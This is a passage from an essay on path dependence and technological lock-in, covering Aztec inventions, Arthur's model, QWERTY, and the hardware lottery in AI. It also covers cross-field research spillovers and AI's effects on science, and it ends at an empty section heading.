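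Archaeology supports part of this list. People in Mexico domesticated their own species of cotton, built terraces and canals, and founded cities and states with no help from Europe or Asia. Farming also began independently in Southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. These were probably not all accidents, though they all followed the end of the last ice age, which may have been a common trigger.

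Other items on the list are less impressive. The Spanish got zero from India by way of the Arabs, and the Maya used it long before the Aztec empire existed. Aztec money consisted mainly of cacao beans and lengths of cotton cloth. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had a grid, but most other Aztec cities had irregular housing around a planned centre, and many old Spanish cities were irregular too. Most Aztec soldiers were commoners who served for a campaign, so "standing professional armies" is an overstatement.

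The wheel is the most disputed example. Barnett and colleagues include it among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs knew of the wheel from children's toys but did not use it for transport. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, argues that people can steer technology.

He is right about the main point. Archaeologists have found small pottery animals with axles and wheels in Mexico, mostly from the first millennium AD. Some came from graves, so they may not have been toys. Nobody has found a cart or a potter's wheel there from before the Spanish arrived.

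The usual explanation is that Mexico had no animals suitable for pulling carts. Drago rejects this because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The second reason is weak because the Incas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the wheeled figurines, and there is no good evidence that they knew of the wheel, so we can't say they rejected it.

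The point about handcarts is better, but it may not show a deliberate choice. Europe had wheels for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common there in the Middle Ages. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, where canoes could carry heavy loads. Carts may have been less useful to the Aztecs than to the Spanish, or perhaps nobody thought of building a large one. Either way, knowing the principle of the wheel did not lead the Aztecs to build carts.

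The order of inventions differed too, as these approximate dates show:

| | Southwest Asia | Mexico and Central America |
|---|---|---|
| Copper smelting | about 5000 BC | about AD 600–700 |
| Wheels | about 3500 BC, on vehicles | first millennium AD, on figurines |
| Writing | about 3300 BC | by about 500 BC |

People in Southwest Asia smelted copper well over a thousand years before they wrote. In Mexico, writing appeared roughly a thousand years before metalworking, which probably arrived from South America. The Incas ruled an empire of millions without a writing system of the usual kind, keeping records on knotted cords instead. The order could vary because none of these technologies strictly requires the others. Large cities did depend on farming, and farming came first in both Southwest Asia and Mexico.

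Drago argues that a claim about what a society would eventually invent is unfalsifiable if it has no time limit. For example, a supporter of the single path could say that the Aztecs would have built carts if they had had another thousand years. That may be true, but we can't find out, because the Spanish arrived with their own carts. Drago also argues that the spread of a technology is not the same as its invention, so the cars in Mexico City today are not evidence of what the Aztecs would have invented. He notes that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state. Comparing only two empires leaves such societies out and makes convergence look more complete than it was.

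Barnett and colleagues compare technology to convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages arrive at similar solutions. They give the example of vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid), which separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago replies that spiders have eight eyes and that humans can't fly, but this isn't very convincing, since different animals have different needs.

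A better reply is that eyes differ in design and are not all completely independent. Insects see well enough with compound eyes, which have no single lens. Octopuses focus by moving the lens, while humans change its shape. Vertebrates and octopuses also both build their eyes using versions of the gene *Pax6* inherited from a common ancestor, so their eyes did not evolve completely independently, just as Hall and Héroult did not work completely independently.

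Convergence is good evidence about which broad kinds of traits and inventions are likely to appear. Animals that need to see detail are likely to evolve some kind of eye, and large farming societies are likely to develop cities and some way of keeping records. Convergence is much weaker evidence about designs, since some societies kept records on knotted cords and others on clay tablets. It is weaker still about dates, since writing appeared in Mexico nearly three thousand years later than in Southwest Asia.

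Design differences can also last. The light-sensitive cells in an octopus's eye face the incoming light, while those in a vertebrate's eye face away from it. The vertebrate's nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot. All vertebrates have kept this arrangement for hundreds of millions of years.

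## How an early lead can fix one technology in place

Technologies can also keep an early design long after the reasons for it have gone. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge (the distance between the rails) of 4 feet 8½ inches, which comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. As Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*, the engineer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on a mining tramway. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Most engineers have favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's, but a new railway benefits from matching the lines it connects to, so nearly every new line copied its neighbours.

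Prerequisites can't explain this outcome, because trains run well on either gauge. Economists explain it by increasing returns to adoption, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people choose it. This can happen because producers learn to make the product better or more cheaply, or because users benefit from having the same thing as everyone else.

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that when technologies compete under increasing returns, chance events can commit an economy to one that is not necessarily the best. He published this result in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), after setting out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

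Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each choice is permanent. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. How much a person benefits from a technology depends on how much they like it and how many people have already adopted it. Nobody owns or promotes either technology.

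Suppose each person values their preferred technology, A or B, at 2 units more than the other, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.5 units to its payoff. Once A is five adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 units, so everyone chooses A, including people who prefer B, and the lead keeps growing. The same happens if B gets five ahead.

Until then, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. A's chance of winning from any lead is therefore the average of its chances from a lead one higher and a lead one lower. The chance is zero when A is five behind and 100 per cent when it is five ahead, so it rises by ten percentage points with each step.

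| A's current lead | Chance that A takes the market | Average number of further adopters before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 60% | 24 |
| 2 | 70% | 21 |
| 3 | 80% | 16 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 |

Someone who knew everybody's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. That would depend on who happened to need new equipment first.

An early lead matters less when each adoption adds less to a technology's appeal. If each one adds 0.1 instead of 0.5, lock-in requires a lead of 21, the contest lasts 441 adopters on average, and a lead of two gives A only a 55 per cent chance of winning. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, a lead corrects itself. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. In that case both technologies survive, and early chance events have no lasting effect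 on their shares.

Neither technology is better overall in this example, but a small change makes lock-in to an inferior one possible. Suppose those who prefer A now value it 4 units more than B, while those who prefer B still value it only 2 units more than A. Society as a whole would do better with A. B now needs a lead of nine to win over everyone, while A still needs a lead of five. B, the worse choice, therefore wins five times in fourteen, or about 36 per cent of the time.

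Arthur also described a version with no chance in it, where everyone has the same preferences. Technology A starts with a payoff of 10 and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and everyone after them chooses A too. Yet if everyone had chosen B, each new adopter after the first thirty or so would have been better off, and so would the group as a whole if it had more than 61 members. The outcome is wasteful, but it would be the same every time if history were rerun.

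Economists have argued mostly about whether markets lock in inferior technologies. The single-path view depends more on whether a different technology could have won. These are separate questions, because either of two equally good technologies could win without any waste, and a wasteful outcome can be inevitable.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are the best-known critics of Arthur's model. As Puffert reports, they argued in 1995 that people can look ahead, so if B would eventually be better, a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and make its money back later. They accepted that an inferior technology can survive when replacing it would cost more than it is worth, but they did not consider this a market failure. Puffert replies that people often can't tell early on which technology will improve more. In any case, foresight helps only when one option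 is better, so it would not have helped Stephenson's contemporaries predict which of two adequate gauges would spread. Arthur also noted that expectations can make lock-in more likely, because people may choose whatever they think others will choose.

The model's assumption that the benefits of adoption keep growing is more of a problem. Arthur recognised that both technologies can survive if those benefits level off. In the example above, if earlier adoptions could add at most 1.5 units in total, everyone would always choose their favourite.

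### Rerunning history in experiments

*The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, reports an experiment in which two platforms competed for users. In 60 runs, quoted in Klein's *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (2009), the participants never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) also cites the experiment in its defence of the standard keyboard. Klein concludes that lock-in effects have no economic significance, which seems too strong, because people in a short experiment have no years of training or expensive equipment to give up if they switch. The result does show that a head start alone isn't enough to trap people.

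An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested whether the same competition has the same winner each time. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided many of the visitors into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Different songs became popular in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The experiment shows the pattern in Arthur's model, where quality rules out some possible winners and early choices decide among the others, although songs are not machines and people can download as many as they like.

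### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the inventor Christopher Sholes first put the keys in alphabetical order, then rearranged them because the typebars (the metal arms that print the letters) kept jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but by the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competitors soon sold typewriters without typebars. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, with ten letters in one row that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

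David thinks QWERTY became the standard because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. The people who developed it used Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and typists had a reason to learn the keyboard that most offices owned. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

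David also suggested that the world had ended up with the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented an alternative in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the gains from switching to it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) describes flaws in the Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while eighteen who had extra training on QWERTY gained only 28 per cent. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The Navy's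 leading expert on such studies was Dvorak himself, who owned the patent on the keyboard and, by one professor's account, ran the experiment.

Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage for Dvorak in the ergonomic studies they preferred, which put it 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent ahead of QWERTY. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, replies that an advantage of this size would normally win in a market with no barriers to switching. Puffert quotes a higher estimate of about 10 per cent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but accepts that retraining typists would cost more than it would gain. This counts against David's suggestion of a costly mistake, but it is also what we would expect if typists are locked in.

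*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) revises the story of QWERTY's origin, arguing that the layout was a clever solution to the jamming problem. Typebars were most likely to jam if they were next to each other, so Sholes gave neighbouring positions to letters that seldom appear together. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would use neighbouring typebars in succession 146 times with QWERTY, 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine, and more often still with an alphabetical layout.

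So Sholes did not choose the layout at random, and it was very good for his typewriter. But this doesn't explain why it won in the 1890s, when other machines had solved the jamming problem in other ways. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but as Puffert points out, they gave no evidence that manufacturers did this in the years that mattered. French typists use AZERTY and German typists use QWERTZ, and both layouts have lasted for more than a century. It seems unlikely that each country found the best keyboard for its language by moving a few letters of QWERTY. QWERTY looks more like one of several nearly equal layouts that became locked in than a costly mistake.

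Britain's small coal wagons are a better example of an early technology that was costly to keep. Puffert cites an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the mines and others owned most of the old wagons, and the savings would come only after most wagons had been replaced, so the railways had little reason to invest in larger ones. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries. Britain replaced the wagons only after it nationalised the railways and the mines.

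### Nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), Robin Cowan argued that this design owed its success to the Cold War. As Puffert summarises the argument, engineers had developed it for submarines, and the American government cared more about quickly showing that nuclear technology had peaceful uses than about finding the best design for power stations. After that, engineers had more experience with light water than with any other design, which made it the sensible choice for the next reactor.

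Cowan also thought that other designs might have turned out better if they had been developed as much. This is hard to test, because the lack of experience that held those designs back also left little evidence of how good they could have become. Some evidence comes from Britain, which built gas-cooled reactors for decades but chose a light-water design for Sizewell B, opened in 1995. Gas cooling may have been worse, or light water may have improved faster because so many other countries were using it. Canada kept its own heavy-water design, so light water's early lead did not drive out every competitor.

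In this case the early lead came from a deliberate decision about submarines. Arthur's "small events" need not be trivial or random, because they include anything outside the model that affects who adopts first. A government's choice can have the same effect as a chance event, although the government could have chosen differently.

### Petrol, steam and electric cars

In the 1890s, petrol, steam and electricity all had a chance of powering the car. Arthur dates petrol's decisive advantage to between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. He warns against relying too heavily on engineering claims like this, and a design on paper is weak evidence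 of how easy a steam car would have been to refill, maintain and start on cold mornings.

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for lock-in among inventors instead of buyers. They counted patents for "dirty" technology (the internal combustion engine) and "clean" technology (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles). To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those whose inventors had sought patents in Europe, Japan and the United States. They examined how each firm's patents related to its own earlier patents, to earlier patents in the countries where its inventors worked, and to fuel prices in its main markets.

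Firms tended to keep patenting in the kind of technology, clean or dirty, that they had already worked on. Inventors also followed the kind of research going on around them. But higher fuel prices favoured clean technology. A 10 per cent higher price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and about 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. In a simulation with fuel prices 40 per cent above their 2005 level, the stock of clean inventions overtook the dirty stock after about fifteen years.

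These estimates are better evidence than a single story about steam cars, because they cover thousands of firms and inventors and use price differences that no single firm controls. But a firm may stick with one technology because of its particular skills or customers, and statistical controls can't remove every such difference. The study suggests that research lock-in is a matter of degree. A century of work on petrol engines made further work on them more attractive, but higher fuel prices still moved inventors away from petrol engines.

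Buyers have since begun switching from petrol too. According to the International Energy Agency, more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric, counting plug-in hybrids. Subsidies and regulation helped, as they did with renewable energy. Petrol's lead lasted about a century, but it wasn't permanent.

### How chips select ideas in AI

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker made a similar argument about AI, that a research idea can succeed because it suits existing computers and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example was the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strength of many connections between simple units. Researchers had worked out the main method of training these networks decades before it became widely useful. Ordinary processors do most of their work in sequence, but a neural network needs huge numbers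 of simple multiplications that can happen at the same time. Graphics chips, developed largely for video games, turned out to be good at this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers could do similar work with a few graphics chips.

This was a lottery in Hooker's sense because such chips came from an unrelated market and suited some ideas much better than others. If neural networks had to wait for them, the delay alone would look like an ordinary missing prerequisite. Once neural networks had succeeded, chip makers began to design for them, which made it harder for ideas that need a different kind of computation to compete.

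The transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, benefited from the same match. Earlier language models usually read a passage one word after another, while a transformer can process all the words of a training passage in parallel, which makes fuller use of a graphics chip. A serious drawback is that its "attention" mechanism compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Researchers have proposed alternatives that need less computation, but the transformer has the increasing returns described in Arthur's model, because each new user brings more software, more trained engineers and more reason to design chips around it.

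In June 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released M1, a model in which most layers used a form of attention that needs less computation than full attention. In October it went back to full attention for M1's successor, M2. Its engineers explained that the lighter form had done worse on multi-step reasoning and had less mature software and hardware support. The first reason suggests that the transformer won on merit, and the second that it won because of its lead. An outsider can't easily separate the two, since engineers might have fixed the reasoning problem if as many people had worked on the lighter form as on full attention.

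Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both released in autumn 2025, keep full attention in about a quarter of their attention layers and use a mechanism that needs less computation in the rest. Arthur's adopters have to choose A or B, but AI developers can combine technologies and replace one part at a time. Lock-in to the transformer should therefore be weaker than lock-in to a railway gauge.

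Hardware is harder to change gradually, because a new chip is expensive to design and needs its own software. Developers have some choice of supplier. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own chips instead of Nvidia's graphics chips. But both kinds of chip are built around multiplying large grids of numbers, so a second supplier does little to help an idea that needs a different kind of computation.

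In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) writes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from investors and government. He counts path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms that could make AI's future branch. His paper argues for these claims but doesn't measure them. A few companies could in principle explore many designs, but they have less reason to if they all compete on similar products and already own billions of dollars' worth of chips suited to one kind of model.

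### Whether different models learn the same thing

Lock-in to one architecture would matter less if all successful architectures learned much the same thing. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as neural networks improve, their representations become more alike because they all reflect the same underlying world. A representation is the long list of numbers that a network produces for each input, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

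To test this, Huh and colleagues compared which things different models represent as similar. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the pictures that a vision model placed closest to it, then checked whether a language model also placed those pictures' captions close together. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, although they were trained only on text. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.

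The agreement between vision and language was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that two models choose exactly the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledged that the models may be alike because researchers share preferences and hardware, and mentioned Hooker's lottery as one possible reason. Most of the models in such tests are neural networks that learned from overlapping internet data on similar chips, so their similar results may come from similar circumstances, as with Hall and Héroult.

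Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a stronger result in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They built a program that translates one text model's representations into another's without any examples of the same sentence represented by both. This would be very difficult if the two models organised language in unrelated ways. The program worked between models with different designs and training data, but most of these were still variants of the transformer.

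In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found that some common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing meaningful in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Different models still tended to represent the same items as close neighbours, but not at the same distances from each other.

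The corrected result gives some support to the single-path view at a coarse level of description. Models that learn about the same world will probably represent dogs as close to wolves, whatever their architecture. But models with similar representations can still differ in what they cost to run, which chips they need and how easily people can check their reasoning. Neither the original comparison nor the corrected one measured these differences.

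## Whether progress in one field speeds up the others

Neural networks benefited from chips developed for video games, and the line attributed to Asimov implies that such spillovers reach every field. We can test this by checking whether all other fields advance faster when one does.

Benefits can pass between fields in at least four ways. Researchers can use another field's findings, as Fleming did with the current Edison had noticed. They can also borrow its tools. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope. A flaw in its main mirror blurred its first images, and scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted for medical screening. People trained in one field can take their skills to another. And one industry's growth can make an input cheaper for everyone else, as happened with graphics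 chips.

But fields also compete for researchers, funding and readers' time. A physicist who leaves to work on AI stops doing physics, and a funder with a fixed budget can give more to one field only by giving less to another.

Suppose field 1 advances by 10 per cent, half of that gain passes to field 2, and a fifth of field 2's gain passes to field 3. The first row of the table shows the result, and each of the other rows adds one complication.

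| | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillovers only | +10% | +5% | +1% |
| Field 3 also loses researchers, which costs it 2% | +10% | +5% | −1% |
| A fifth of field 2's gain also returns to field 1 | +11.1% | +5.6% | +1.1% |

In the first row, every field is brighter, but if the three started level, field 1 is now about 9 per cent ahead of field 3. In the second row, the same advance leaves field 3 worse off than it would have been without the advance.

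The third row bears on a thesis of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. *Accelerating Returns and the Qualitative Engine for Science* (Liao, 2026) describes it as the claim that advances in computing, AI, brain science and biotechnology amplify one another until progress becomes roughly exponential. The thesis depends on how large the spillovers between fields are. In the example, a gain that goes from field 1 to field 2 and back returns at a tenth of its size (½ × ⅕), so the loop adds little. If nine tenths passed in each direction, the original 10 per cent gain would grow to about 53 per cent. It would grow without limit only if the gain came back at least as large as it left.

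### Estimates from patents and firms

*Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) measured spillovers between fields using 1.8 million US patents. In its model, the number of new inventions in a field depends on the existing stock of inventions in every field, weighted by how much the inventing field builds on each. If all the weights were equal, every field would draw on one common pool of knowledge, which is close to the claim in the Asimov line. If each field built only on itself, advances in one field would not spread to others.

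They estimated the weights from citations between patents in 1975–1994, including how many years each field usually took to build on another. They then predicted each field's patenting in 1995–2004 from earlier patenting in its "upstream" fields, the ones it builds on. They left out citations within a field to isolate spillovers between fields.

Among 36 broad fields, 10 per cent more predicted patenting was associated with 8 per cent more actual patenting. Some of this is because large fields stay large. But when Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field with its own usual level, the figure was still about 8.5 per cent for the broad fields, and 3 to 4 per cent for 353 narrower ones.

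One example compares coatings with nuclear and X-ray technology, which had similar rates of patenting in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of its outside input from electrical measuring, and coatings drew a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next decade, patenting grew much faster in the chemical group than in electrical measuring. After 1995, coatings grew twice as fast as nuclear and X-ray technology.

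These figures apply when all of a field's upstream fields advance together. If only one of them advances by 10 per cent, and it supplies a quarter of the input, predicted patenting rises by about 2.5 per cent and actual patenting by roughly 1 or 2 per cent. The one-half in the example above is therefore probably too high for a single pair of fields.

The spillovers were also concentrated, with each narrow field depending mainly on about ten others. This dependence was often stronger in one direction. For example, makers of computer peripherals drew more on communications technology than the reverse. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that knowledge is "neither global" nor local, which counts against both the idea that progress spreads everywhere and the idea that fields develop in isolation.

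This evidence has two weaknesses. It rests on patent counts, which don't measure whether the extra inventions mattered. The result also depends on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data. Those fields had an exceptional boom in these years, and advances in other fields may not spread as well.

A firm's research can also hurt its rivals by giving it an advantage over them. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated this loss from the benefit of shared knowledge. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) explain in a follow-up, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, that the method measures how close firms are in the kinds of technology they patent and, separately, in the industries they sell in. Two firms that patent similar technologies but sell in different industries can learn from each other without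 competing for customers.

Firms might all do more research at once because a promising opportunity has appeared, which could look like a spillover. To deal with this, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms for reasons unrelated to its promise. They found that the benefits to other firms outweighed the losses to rivals, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm doing the research. With data up to 2015, Lucking and colleagues put the return on a little extra research at 57.7 per cent for society and 13.6 per cent for the firm. They also found that a firm lost market value and patented less when its rivals did more research.

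This is stronger evidence than patent counts alone, because it includes firms' sales and market value. But correcting for shared opportunities cut the estimated effect of spillovers on market value by two thirds.

The usual version of the method also can't show whether knowledge reaches distant fields. It scores each pair of firms by how much their patents overlap across classes. If each firm has half its patents in a shared class and the rest in classes of its own, the score is 0.5. If they share no class, the score is zero, so the method assumes that no knowledge spreads between them. When Lucking and colleagues allowed for spillovers between classes that often occur together in the same firm, the estimated effects of both shared knowledge and rivalry on market value were about 60 per cent larger. Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller firms brought less benefit to society,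 because these firms work more in technological niches. An advance in a niche may therefore do little for most other fields.

Losing customers to a rival is also different from losing researchers or grants to another field. We can't use these estimates to work out how much a boom in one science holds back neighbouring fields.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Somebody has to bring useful knowledge from one field into another. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active in research. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

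They divided the scientists' work into 3,076 small subfields, grouping papers by subject matter rather than by who cited whom. They compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths.

| Papers in the subfield after the death | Change relative to similar subfields |
|---|---|
| By the scientist's former co-authors | −20.7% |
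| By people who had never worked with the scientist | +8.6% |
| By everyone | +5.2%, not clearly different from zero |

The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They worked on central questions in the subfield, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its existing literature. The growth was strongest among the most influential work. The number of newcomers' papers in the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise.

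Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the star scientists had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem not to have wanted to challenge them. After a star's death, though, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators still influenced funding or publication.

This suggests that who leads a field can affect its direction as well as its speed. Total output barely changed after the death, so a believer in the single path could reply, with some justification, that other people just took over work on the same questions. But the newcomers approached those questions with different knowledge, and other scientists found a good deal of their work useful. Much of that spillover did not happen while the star was alive.

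These results rest on counts of papers, grants and citations, so they don't show whether different treatments or technologies followed. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to sciences organised differently, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams may make up a whole field.

### AI as a tool for other sciences

AI could plausibly help every field, because scientists can use it to search for patterns in almost any kind of data, but it helps some fields more than others. *AI in Science*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, contrasts biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where the anomalies that might point to a new theory are rare.

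In the best-known study of AI's effect on scientists, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

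As a group, however, papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues measured how widely batches of papers were spread in a language model's representations of them, and found that the spread was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. The topics with the most AI papers tended to be those with the most data.

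The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers, which were only 0.75 per cent of the total, with other papers. It does not mean that AI shrank science by that much, as people sometimes say. If all the AI papers were additional to what scientists would otherwise have written, science as a whole would cover at least as much ground as before. It would narrow only if AI drew scientists away from questions they would otherwise have studied. That is plausible, given how well AI users' careers go, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also come from the years before large language models.

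Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, also found that research using AI is concentrated in fewer topics. Their sample included 227 million works in 46 fields. Papers that used AI cited computer science more than other papers did, but didn't cite other outside fields more. So AI seems to have brought more computer science into other fields without connecting those fields more closely to each other.

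Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, using more than a million publications. They counted work as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth, against a baseline of about 10%. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining old ideas in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem were relatively better at introducing new concepts, as measured by new phrases.

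Both results could be true. If a hundred chemists each apply the same kind of neural network to a different molecule, each paper may contain a new combination, while the hundred papers together explore a small area. But Ding and colleagues' measure relies partly on citations, and AI papers may attract citations just because AI is fashionable. Castro-Torres and colleagues call the extra citations that AI papers receive "unwarranted". All three studies also took their papers from the same database, OpenAlex, so they are less independent than they look.

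The effect may depend on the tool. AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of proteins. Bazzichi and colleagues report a 2026 study by Hill and Stein, which found that after AlphaFold2 appeared, basic research increased on proteins whose shape had been unknown, compared with those whose shape scientists already knew. Here AI provided the missing data, which made neglected subjects easier to study.

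Economic models don't settle which effect will be stronger. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, AI first encourages firms to combine more distant ideas by making such combinations easier. As AI takes over more research tasks, rivals also innovate faster, so each firm has less time to profit from a discovery before a newer one replaces it. Beyond a certain point, firms can therefore switch to safer, smaller improvements. Bazzichi and colleagues also describe models by the economist Joshua Gans that predict almost the opposite. In those, moderately capable AI favours incremental work, and only very capable AI leads scientists towards novel questions. Nobody has yet tested these turning points against data.

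### Whether more papers mean faster progress

Some critics think AI could slow science as a whole, even while it helps individual scientists. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Requarth repeats a comparison from an earlier analysis, in which using AI to speed up research is like adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. In research, the delay might come from slow experiments, too few people able to check results, or career incentives that reward a long list of papers over a risky idea.

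A bottleneck elsewhere in research explains why AI might fail to speed science up. To show that AI would slow it down, critics need a further step, such as limited attention. Suppose 100 papers appear in a field each month, 20 of them valuable, and scientists can read 100 a month. AI then triples the number of papers to 300, but only 30 are valuable. The field is producing more good work, yet scientists who pick 100 papers at random will read about 10 good ones instead of 20.

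Scientists don't choose papers at random, and AI might help them find good papers or spot bad ones. The argument is strongest if AI helps people write papers more than it helps them judge papers. There is some evidence that quality is a concern. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in most fields, though not in some of the physical sciences and engineering, journals retracted papers that used AI more often than other papers. Closer scrutiny of those papers could explain part of the difference.

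If the number of papers can diverge from actual progress like this, most of the evidence on spillovers is less informative than its size suggests. The studies by Hao, Ding, Castro-Torres, Azoulay and their colleagues relied on publications and citations, and Acemoglu and colleagues counted patents. A scientist who publishes three times as many papers has not necessarily discovered three times as much. The estimates by Bloom and Lucking and their colleagues are less affected by this problem, but they concern companies, and many scientific discoveries never show up in a company's sales.

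The critics' argument also applies mainly to AI as a tool for people who still choose the questions, run the experiments and read the results. AI that could do those things well would remove some of the bottlenecks, but not all, since cells still take time to grow and patients in a trial still take time to get better. Fields that depend on such experiments would gain less than mathematics or software, and the gap between them would widen.

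## Whether a head start in AI lasts

AI is largely software, and software is one of the things AI is best at improving, so an advance in AI may bring the next one sooner. A small head start could therefore grow. Suppose a team discovers a better way to train models a year before anyone else would have. Advances due ten years later might then arrive several years early, exactly one year early, or hardly early at all. "Early" here means earlier than in the same world without the team's discovery, not earlier than a rival company.

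The earlier calculation, in which a burst of research produced a fixed time shift, assumed that the burst did not affect the later pace. That assumption is doubtful for AI, so we need a more general model.

### The idea-production equation

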